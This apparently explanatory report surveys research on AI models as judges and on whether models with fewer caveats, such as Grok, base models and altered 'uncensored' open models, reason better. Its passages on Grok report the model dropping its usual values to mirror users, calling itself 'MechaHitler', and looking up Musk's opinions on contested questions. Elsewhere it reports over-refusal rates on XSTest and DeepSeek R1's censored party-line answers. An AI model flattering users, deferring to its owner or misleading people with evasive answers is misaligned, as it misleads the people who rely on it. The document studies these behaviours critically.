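Two differences summarise the pattern. If *u* is the share of decisions that uphold the conviction, then

$$P = u_{\text{precedent for conviction}} - u_{\text{precedent for reversal}}$$

$$S = u_{\text{unsympathetic}} - u_{\text{sympathetic}}$$

A formalist's decisions depend heavily on precedent (a high *P*) and very little on sympathy for the defendant (an *S* near zero). In Posner and Saran's regression, *P* was 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for students and −0.15 for judges, while *S* was −0.06, 0.01 and 0.35 respectively. GPT-4o therefore decided much as the students did. Precedent had no significant effect on the judges, but they were clearly harder on the defendant they had reason to dislike.

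Each version had only about eight judges, so the judges' percentages are rough. Their negative *P* would mean that they tended to decide against the precedent, but this is probably chance. GPT-4o's formalism also has limits, since it upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs where the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it leans towards upholding because most real appeals fail.

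Grimmelman and colleagues argue that models produce persuasive legal prose without the reasoning that makes a ruling legitimate. The written explanations complicate this objection. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations and the judges in 61% of theirs. No explanation from any group mentioned sympathy, although it had affected the judges' decisions, so judges' stated reasons can also differ from the actual causes. The objection works better as a point about accountability, because judges, unlike models, answer for their rulings in public, through appeals and their careers.

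Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decides like students and nobody thinks students make better judges. One experiment doesn't establish this. Students lack experience that matters in many cases, but they may be better at ignoring a defendant's personality when the law requires it. Formalists and realists disagree about whether ignoring it is a virtue.

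### Later models and a second case

Posner and Saran reran the appeal on six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, and on GPT-4o at other settings. In 12 of the 14 reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Only GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges. Models that were closer to the students could still differ widely from them. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for the original GPT-4o.

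Sympathy had some effect in four of the eight reruns in which the model read every document in full, and in one of those four the effect was reversed. Posner and Saran suspect that summarising had removed the subtle signs of sympathy from the version GPT-4o read, but this is unlikely because those details were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

They found a similar contrast in a more ordinary case. A passenger injured in a car accident sued the driver, and the court had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps some damages, or of Nebraska, which doesn't. Neither the law nor sympathy significantly affected the decisions of 61 judges, whereas the models mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy.

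### Attempts to make the model judge differently

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it forecast 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version of the case. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation, usually to dismiss it. Sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. Asking it to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing important.

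When the model was asked to act as a legal scholar and assess the trial court, it showed a sympathy effect, which Posner and Saran count as a step towards how the human judges behaved. But as they describe it, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

The most revealing attempt used Lon Fuller's 1949 article in which five fictional judges with different philosophies rule on the case of trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. Posner and Saran had GPT-4o predict how each judge would decide the version of their test appeal with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. When they told it to adopt each philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

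When instructed to act as a legal realist, GPT-4o wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold those who enable war crimes to account. The instruction changed its reasons but not its conclusion. A reader who saw only the realist opinion might think the model had weighed the consequences and happened to agree with the precedent.

### Rival theories of law in newer models

Newer models are also better at describing a legal philosophy than at using it to decide cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on US Supreme Court opinions. A law professor helped define 14 pairs of rival views, such as formalism versus pragmatism (which considers real-world consequences) and following a law's text versus following its purpose.

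In one task, the models read 220 opinions and marked which side of each pair the reasoning favoured, or marked the pair as hard to judge. Three people with legal training had done the same task and agreed with one another 69% of the time. The best models agreed with them about as often. Formalism versus pragmatism was among the easiest pairs for both people and models, while formal equality versus correcting group disadvantages was one of the hardest.

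In the other task, the models predicted how an unnamed justice answered the main legal question in a case. Each of the 110 cases had one majority opinion and one dissent, which gave opposite answers. Without information about the justice, a model gives the same answer for both and scores exactly 50%. Zheng and colleagues then supplied a profile of the justice's views on the 14 pairs, drawn from earlier opinions.

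| Average of ten models | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on majority opinions | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Correct on dissents | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Correct overall | 50.0% | 61.7% |

The profile helped, and not only by revealing the justice's politics. Without the pair closest to party politics, limited versus active government, the gain was still about ten points. The models' success rates ranged from 71% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which hardly used the profile.

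Even with a profile, the average model was wrong about most dissenters. The cases date from 2005 to 2025, so the models probably remembered how the Court had ruled, and the justice's philosophy often didn't change that answer. GPT-4o similarly stuck to its verdict in the war crimes appeal. Testing models on cases decided after their training would show how much of this is memory. The models were also predicting someone else's decision, so the results don't show which theory of law a model follows when it decides a case itself.

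### Whether alignment training causes the formalism

Posner and Saran tested only finished models, so their experiment can't show where the formalism comes from. They favour the explanation that models learn it in pretraining, because most writing about courts, including judges' own opinions, repeats the official story that judges simply apply the rules, and a model trained on this writing will decide cases that way. They add that this explanation wouldn't apply to models trained on human feedback. But GPT-4o is such a model, so its behaviour could come from either pretraining or the feedback training.

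Alignment training could plausibly contribute. It teaches models to play the roles they are given, and Posner and Saran's system prompt told GPT-4o to act as an appeals judge, whose official role excludes sympathy. It also teaches models not to treat people differently because of their nationality. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so this training might have led GPT-4o to treat the two men alike.

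Finished models don't share a legal philosophy. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised whether to break a contract when a better offer arrives and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. The models were probably pretrained on much of the same public text, so a gap this wide suggests that later training matters, although the companies' pretraining data may also differ.

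To separate the two sources, researchers would have to give the four versions of the appeal to one open model, such as OLMo 3, after each stage of its training, and calculate *P* and *S* each time. The base model would need the case in a form it can continue, such as a court record that breaks off just before the ruling. If the base model already followed precedent and ignored sympathy, pretraining would be the likely source. If sympathy affected the base model but no longer did after preference optimisation, alignment training would have removed that effect. The experiment would also need a control copy trained on unrelated text. The war crimes file is probably too long for a small model to handle well, so it would be better to start with the car accident.

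## Models that add fewer caveats

Because alignment training can change a model's conclusions as well as its tone, some people look for models that have had less of it. Three kinds of model have a reputation for speaking freely. The first is base models, which have had no alignment training. The second is Grok, which has had a lot of alignment training, but its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, gave it a blunter character than competing models have. The third is altered versions of open models such as Gemma and Qwen, which outsiders have changed to refuse less and published as "uncensored".

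Admirers often treat bluntness as a sign of good judgement. Fox News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit over ChatGPT triggering users delusional spiral* describes a yes-or-no question to which Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no", while Gemini's and Claude's responses described the situation as too nuanced for a definite answer. Grok's and ChatGPT's answers were equally definite, but at least one was wrong. The talk-show host Katie Miller wrote that the responses made it clear which AI the military should use, and that Grok's best feature was truth-seeking. Musk likewise called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

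### The argument from fewer caveats

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Alignment training adds caveats to a model's answers.
2. Caveats distort the model's conclusions.
3. Base models, Grok and altered open models lack these caveats.
4. Their conclusions are therefore sounder.

Training makes many models add caveats, but the effect depends on the training data. Instruction tuning made three model families choose neutral answers more often, while fine-tuning on Alpaca hardly changed how neutral Llama was about immigration. The effect on refusals also varies. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned versions of open models on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch exaggerated caution. In English, the aligned version of Gemma 3 27B refused 15% of the prompts and the unaligned version 1%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the aligned version refused 7% and the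 unaligned version 8%.

Whether caveats distort a conclusion depends on the evidence for it. One way to see this is to score a claim by how far the stated probability *p* is from the truth, where *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{penalty} = (p - o)^2$$

Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a small fine raises turnout. Answering "probably", meaning 70%, gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating the claim as certain gives 0.30. If the evidence instead makes the claim 95% likely, the same "probably" gives an average penalty of 0.11, and certainty gives 0.05. Both answers support the same conclusion in each case. Removing caveats therefore improves some answers and makes others worse, and removing all of them loses the information in the good ones.

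Training can also distort an answer without adding caveats, and DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest example. *R1dacted* (2025) collects 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, and describes one typical response as a template that speaks well of China but doesn't accurately answer the question. DeepSeek V3, which contributed to R1's training, also gave such responses, but much less often. This is strong evidence that training can change content, and it supports the general suspicion behind the argument. But a confident party-line answer contains no caveats, so anyone who measured candor by counting caveats would rate it among the model's more candid answers.

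Grok only partly fits the description of a model that adds fewer caveats. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Grok 4.3 mentioned opposing views slightly less often than GPT-5.5 did, but it refused more requests and was far less even-handed. Despite its reputation for bluntness, it also avoided taking a position on abortion far more often than GPT-5.5 did in Timoneda's audit.

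Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A model that avoids one source of error can have more of another, as when a base model has difficulty following the question. The best evidence for the argument comes from moral dilemmas, where base Llama 3.1 and Centaur lacked the strong biases of the chat version. On insurance disputes, by contrast, the tuned version of the largest Llama model matched ordinary readers much better than its base version.

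### Grok's instructions

Outsiders know more about Grok's instructions than about those of most competitors. xAI began publishing its system prompts after two unauthorised changes to them. One led to political censorship and the other, in May 2025, to racially charged statements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic published the prompts for its apps, but found no such disclosure from OpenAI, Google or Meta for their leading models. xAI also publishes text that it adds to requests from software developers, who might otherwise assume that they are using the model without a system prompt.

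Several of the instructions concern politics. According to NDTV, the version that xAI published after the May incident described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI added an instruction in July 2025 to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users complained of a shift to the right. Both instructions concern which sources to distrust, not how many caveats to add, and distrusting a source can directly change a conclusion.

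*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes another instruction, which covers users who demand a partisan answer or a particular format for a subjective political question. It lets Grok ignore the user's restriction and look for a truthful, nonpartisan view instead. Grok could therefore answer a demand for a "yes" with a paragraph of qualifications, which is roughly what Gemini and Claude did in the exchange that Miller found unimpressive.

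xAI has also run an experiment on bluntness, though not by choice. After Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X in July 2025, the company tested the lines of its system prompt separately to find the cause. Willison (2025), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces the result. One of the lines responsible told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Two others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI concluded that, with some posts, these lines made Grok drop its usual values to keep the reply engaging. An instruction to speak bluntly had therefore changed the substance of the replies, and the change seems to have come from mirroring users rather than from better reasoning.

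A model's published instructions don't fully explain its behavior. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the war in Gaza, although The Decoder notes that its system prompt did not tell it to. It did not do this when asked about the best type of mango. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk might have said. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, according to a later post by Willison (2025).

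The New York Times repeatedly asked Grok the same survey questions to track the effect of xAI's changes. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). If the changes had only made Grok less polite about opinions it already held, its answers should have become firmer without changing direction.

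The system prompt's effect is hard to isolate in the Times's test, because xAI could also have changed the model. Kröger and Barkett (2025) kept the model fixed in *Don't Change My View*. They gave Grok 4 either its published prompt or a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and asked it general questions about politics, society and religion. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used a statistical test to check whether two batches of answers differed by more than chance. The test found a difference in all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and in none of the 13 in which it had not. Even a typing error in a prompt can produce a positive result, so the test shows that instructions alone change Grok's text, but not that they change its conclusions.

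### Two releases of Grok on abortion

Timoneda ran his abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and tested Grok 4.3 five months later. In the script, the user presses twice for a direct answer.

Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, both to the original question and when first pressed for one. After being pressed a second time, it gave a position to 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Its answers closely matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 out of 10 (always legal) for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives.

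Grok 4.3 took positions sooner. It gave one to 34% of strong liberals immediately and, by the second time it was pressed, to 62% of moderate conservatives. But it no longer agreed with liberals. Its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on the turn, compared with 3.6 for moderate conservatives and 0.8 for strong conservatives.

Grok 4.3 therefore answered more readily at first, but it also gave liberal users a very different answer. A strongly liberal user would have heard from the older version that abortion should nearly always be legal and from the newer one that it needs substantial limits. If caution had only been hiding the model's conclusion, the newer version should have given the same answer as the older one, only earlier in the conversation. At most one of the two conclusions can come from sounder reasoning, and users can't tell which from the tone.

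Scoring refusals as 5 hides nearly all of this, because the two releases then average 5.10 and 4.72. The comparison is limited, however, because a single model judged the answers, Timoneda did not plan the February test as part of the study, and many of the averages are based on few answers. He also can't say whether xAI intended the change.

### Six models before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of Sweden's September 2026 election, is the largest recent comparison of Grok with its competitors. The researchers combined each of 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voting-advice questionnaires, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media post. They wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each request. Six models each received all 24,717 prompts and returned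 146,350 usable texts in Swedish out of a possible 148,302.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into refusals and five levels of support, from "only pro", where the text mentions no opposing view, to "only con". The researchers converted the levels to a scale from +2 to −2 and averaged the scores for the neutral requests to get each model's position on every proposal.

For each model, the table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of its texts were of one kind, and how closely its positions matched those of the other five models on average.

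| Model | Mostly "only pro" texts | Mostly balanced texts | Average correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0.82 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 0.77 |

Grok added fewer caveats than the other models in these tasks. It also took different positions, chiefly on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It also favoured life sentences for teenagers (+1.07 against +0.36) and a public ban on burqas and niqabs (+1.36 against +0.54) more strongly. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects these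 differences to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

Some of the differences may come from how the models interpret the request. A "neutral" prompt could be a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites arguments for one side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when the wording was neutral. On average, the five other models supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found the same problem in a separate experiment, where templated prompts exaggerated a model's lean towards whatever position the template contained.

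Grok also complied with openly positive requests slightly more often than any other model, at 93%. A model that follows the prompt's suggestion and leaves out the other side will score high on every proposal, including conservative ones, so Grok's high scores on burqas and life sentences are weak evidence of conservative views. The third legal gender is a better test because Grok went against the prompt's wording there, writing 37 texts against the proposal, 12 in favour and 25 balanced ones, for a score of −0.46. Grok reached a different conclusion from the other models on that issue, so it can't just have left the caveats out of the answer they would have given.

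These results do not show that Grok supports one party. By average distance, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. The differences between parties were not statistically reliable for any model. People have not finished checking the automatic labels, and the study did not score whether the texts were accurate or well argued. A one-sided essay may be what the user asked for, but a voter who reads it to decide how to vote sees only the reasons for one side.

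Grok 4.3 has a reputation as a conservative model, but it often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's audit, so how conservative it appears also depends on the questions, the country and the format.

### PoliticsBench and a doubtful base model

Comparing a developer's base and tuned models should be cleaner, since they share their pretraining. Khetan and Khetan made this comparison with Qwen 3, using a test in which models act out 20 political scenarios. In one, a city installs security cameras, a privacy group asks the model's character to sue, and the police later interrogate the character by mistake. Each scenario has four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models score the answers on ten traits, and these scores are combined into one score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

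The base and tuned models have almost identical averages in one part of the paper, 25.7 and 26.1, but another part gives 20.0 and 25.2. Both models scored 4.54 out of 5 for commitment to a position. If these results are taken at face value, tuning left the model's politics nearly unchanged and made it no more hesitant, which would count against the claim that training adds caveats.

But the "base" model may not be a base model. The two versions appear in the second set of results as "A22B" and "A22B-2507", which look like successive releases of the same chat model. An ordinary base model would also struggle with the test, which required a 700-word answer in an exact two-part format and then a reflection on the role-play. The comparison is probably between two assistants, in which case it can't show what alignment training did.

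PoliticsBench also mixes bluntness with politics in its scoring. "Moral certainty" counts as a right-wing trait, with a weight of −1, and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one, with a weight of 0.875. On a 20-point scale with its middle at 10, these two traits add

$$-(\text{certainty}-10)+0.875\,(\text{pragmatism}-10)$$

to a model's political score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.04 for certainty and 17.75 for pragmatism, which adds 6.7 points. Grok 4.1 scored 17.87 and 10.16, which subtracts 7.7. The two models are 45.4 points apart overall, so nearly a third of that gap comes from how certain and how nuanced their answers sounded. A model that dropped its caveats and kept every policy position would move to the right on this test.

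### Open models altered to refuse less

Comparing an open model with an altered version of itself avoids many of the differences between Grok and GPT, because both versions have the same size, pretraining and earlier alignment training. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and altered versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B. The models predicted whether the prices of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, using the same analysts' notes and debate transcripts. They made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks of market data, each with a confidence estimate and one sentence of self-criticism.

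| Measure | Gemma, original → altered | Qwen, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words of concession per 100 words of self-criticism | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

The original models never refused the task, so the alteration had no refusals to remove, but it still changed the predictions. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt and became more optimistic about the same evidence, but neither became better at predicting. The altered Gemma did better than the original in weeks when the market rose and worse in weeks when it fell, as expected of a model that predicts a rise more often. "Uncensored" describes the altered models' style poorly, because they used words of concession such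 as "although" more often. In Gemma, words of doubt and concession combined became slightly more frequent.

Fafuła chose the list of doubt words after collecting the data, so the results in those rows are more tentative than the rise in optimism, which he had predicted. Better reasoning would also be hard to detect in this task, because weekly share price movements are close to random. The experiment is good evidence that reducing refusals can change unrelated conclusions, but it provides little evidence about whether an altered model would argue better about compulsory voting.

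Tests with known answers are more informative about skill. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models before and after a similar alteration, using competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, the altered models did worse, typically by 5% to 30% of their original score, so a model that had scored 60% would fall to between 42% and 57%.

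Other alterations do less damage. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews versions of R1 that outsiders retrained on factual answers to questions the original suppressed. It reports that these versions refused fewer political questions and that their general reasoning was preserved, not improved. On Tiananmen Square, such a model is more useful than the original because it supplies facts the original withheld, and people are right to prefer it for that reason. The review also rejects the idea that censorship merely covers up an otherwise neutral model.

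No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored the quality of an altered model's arguments on contested political, legal or moral questions. The available tests measure positions, refusals or performance in subjects with an answer key. The claim that altered models reason better about abortion or the minimum wage has therefore apparently not been tested directly, and the nearest evidence, from mathematics and science, mostly suggests that they reason worse.

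### A comparison that could isolate caveats

Every comparison so far changes something besides caveats.

| Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|
| Grok and GPT | Training data, size, instructions and intended character |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | Training, probably size, and possibly instructions |
| Base and tuned model | The ability to follow the question, and the positions in the tuning data |
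| Altered and original model | Optimism, confidence and sometimes general ability |

The simplest approach is to delete the caveats from finished answers and have people judge both versions. This would show how caveats affect readers, but not whether learning to add them affects the model's reasoning, because the model had already reached its conclusion before the caveats were deleted.

To test that, researchers would have to vary the training, as in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). That study retrained models to be warm and some of the same models to be cold, then compared them on factual tasks such as medical questions. The warm versions were less reliable, so training in a style can affect accuracy. This gives the argument from fewer caveats some indirect support, because training that changes how much a model hedges might also affect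 its accuracy.

A similar experiment on caveats could start with one open model and a few thousand answers to contested questions. Researchers would prepare two versions of each answer, with the same conclusion and the same reasons in the same order, but replace the caveats in one version with harmless sentences of the same length. They would train one copy of the model on the answers with caveats, another on the answers without them, and a control copy on the same amount of unrelated text. Each copy would need several training runs to separate the effect of the caveats from chance.

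The test questions should not appear in the training data, and some should have answers that can be checked, such as whether an argument is valid, what a body of research found, or how ordinary readers understand a contract. For contested questions, experts from opposing sides could score the reasons without knowing which copy produced them. An editor would first have to remove the caveats from all the answers, because otherwise the experts might be scoring the tone. If the copies get about 70% of questions right, researchers would need roughly 1,300 questions to detect a five-point difference in accuracy, or fewer if the copies tend to fail on the same ones.

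They would also have to track which questions each copy answers. In the study of warmth, the original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical questions, the warm version refused 50 and the cold version refused 710. If the copy trained on caveats refused the hardest questions, it would seem more accurate than it is.

Finally, the researchers could ask each copy to answer both with and without caveats. If the copy trained on caveats, when told to omit them, reaches the same conclusions as the other copy and gives equally good reasons, then the caveats were only presentation, and a user could remove them with one sentence in the prompt. If its reasons are still worse without the caveats, then learning to hedge has made its reasoning worse, and this would be the evidence that the argument from fewer caveats currently lacks.
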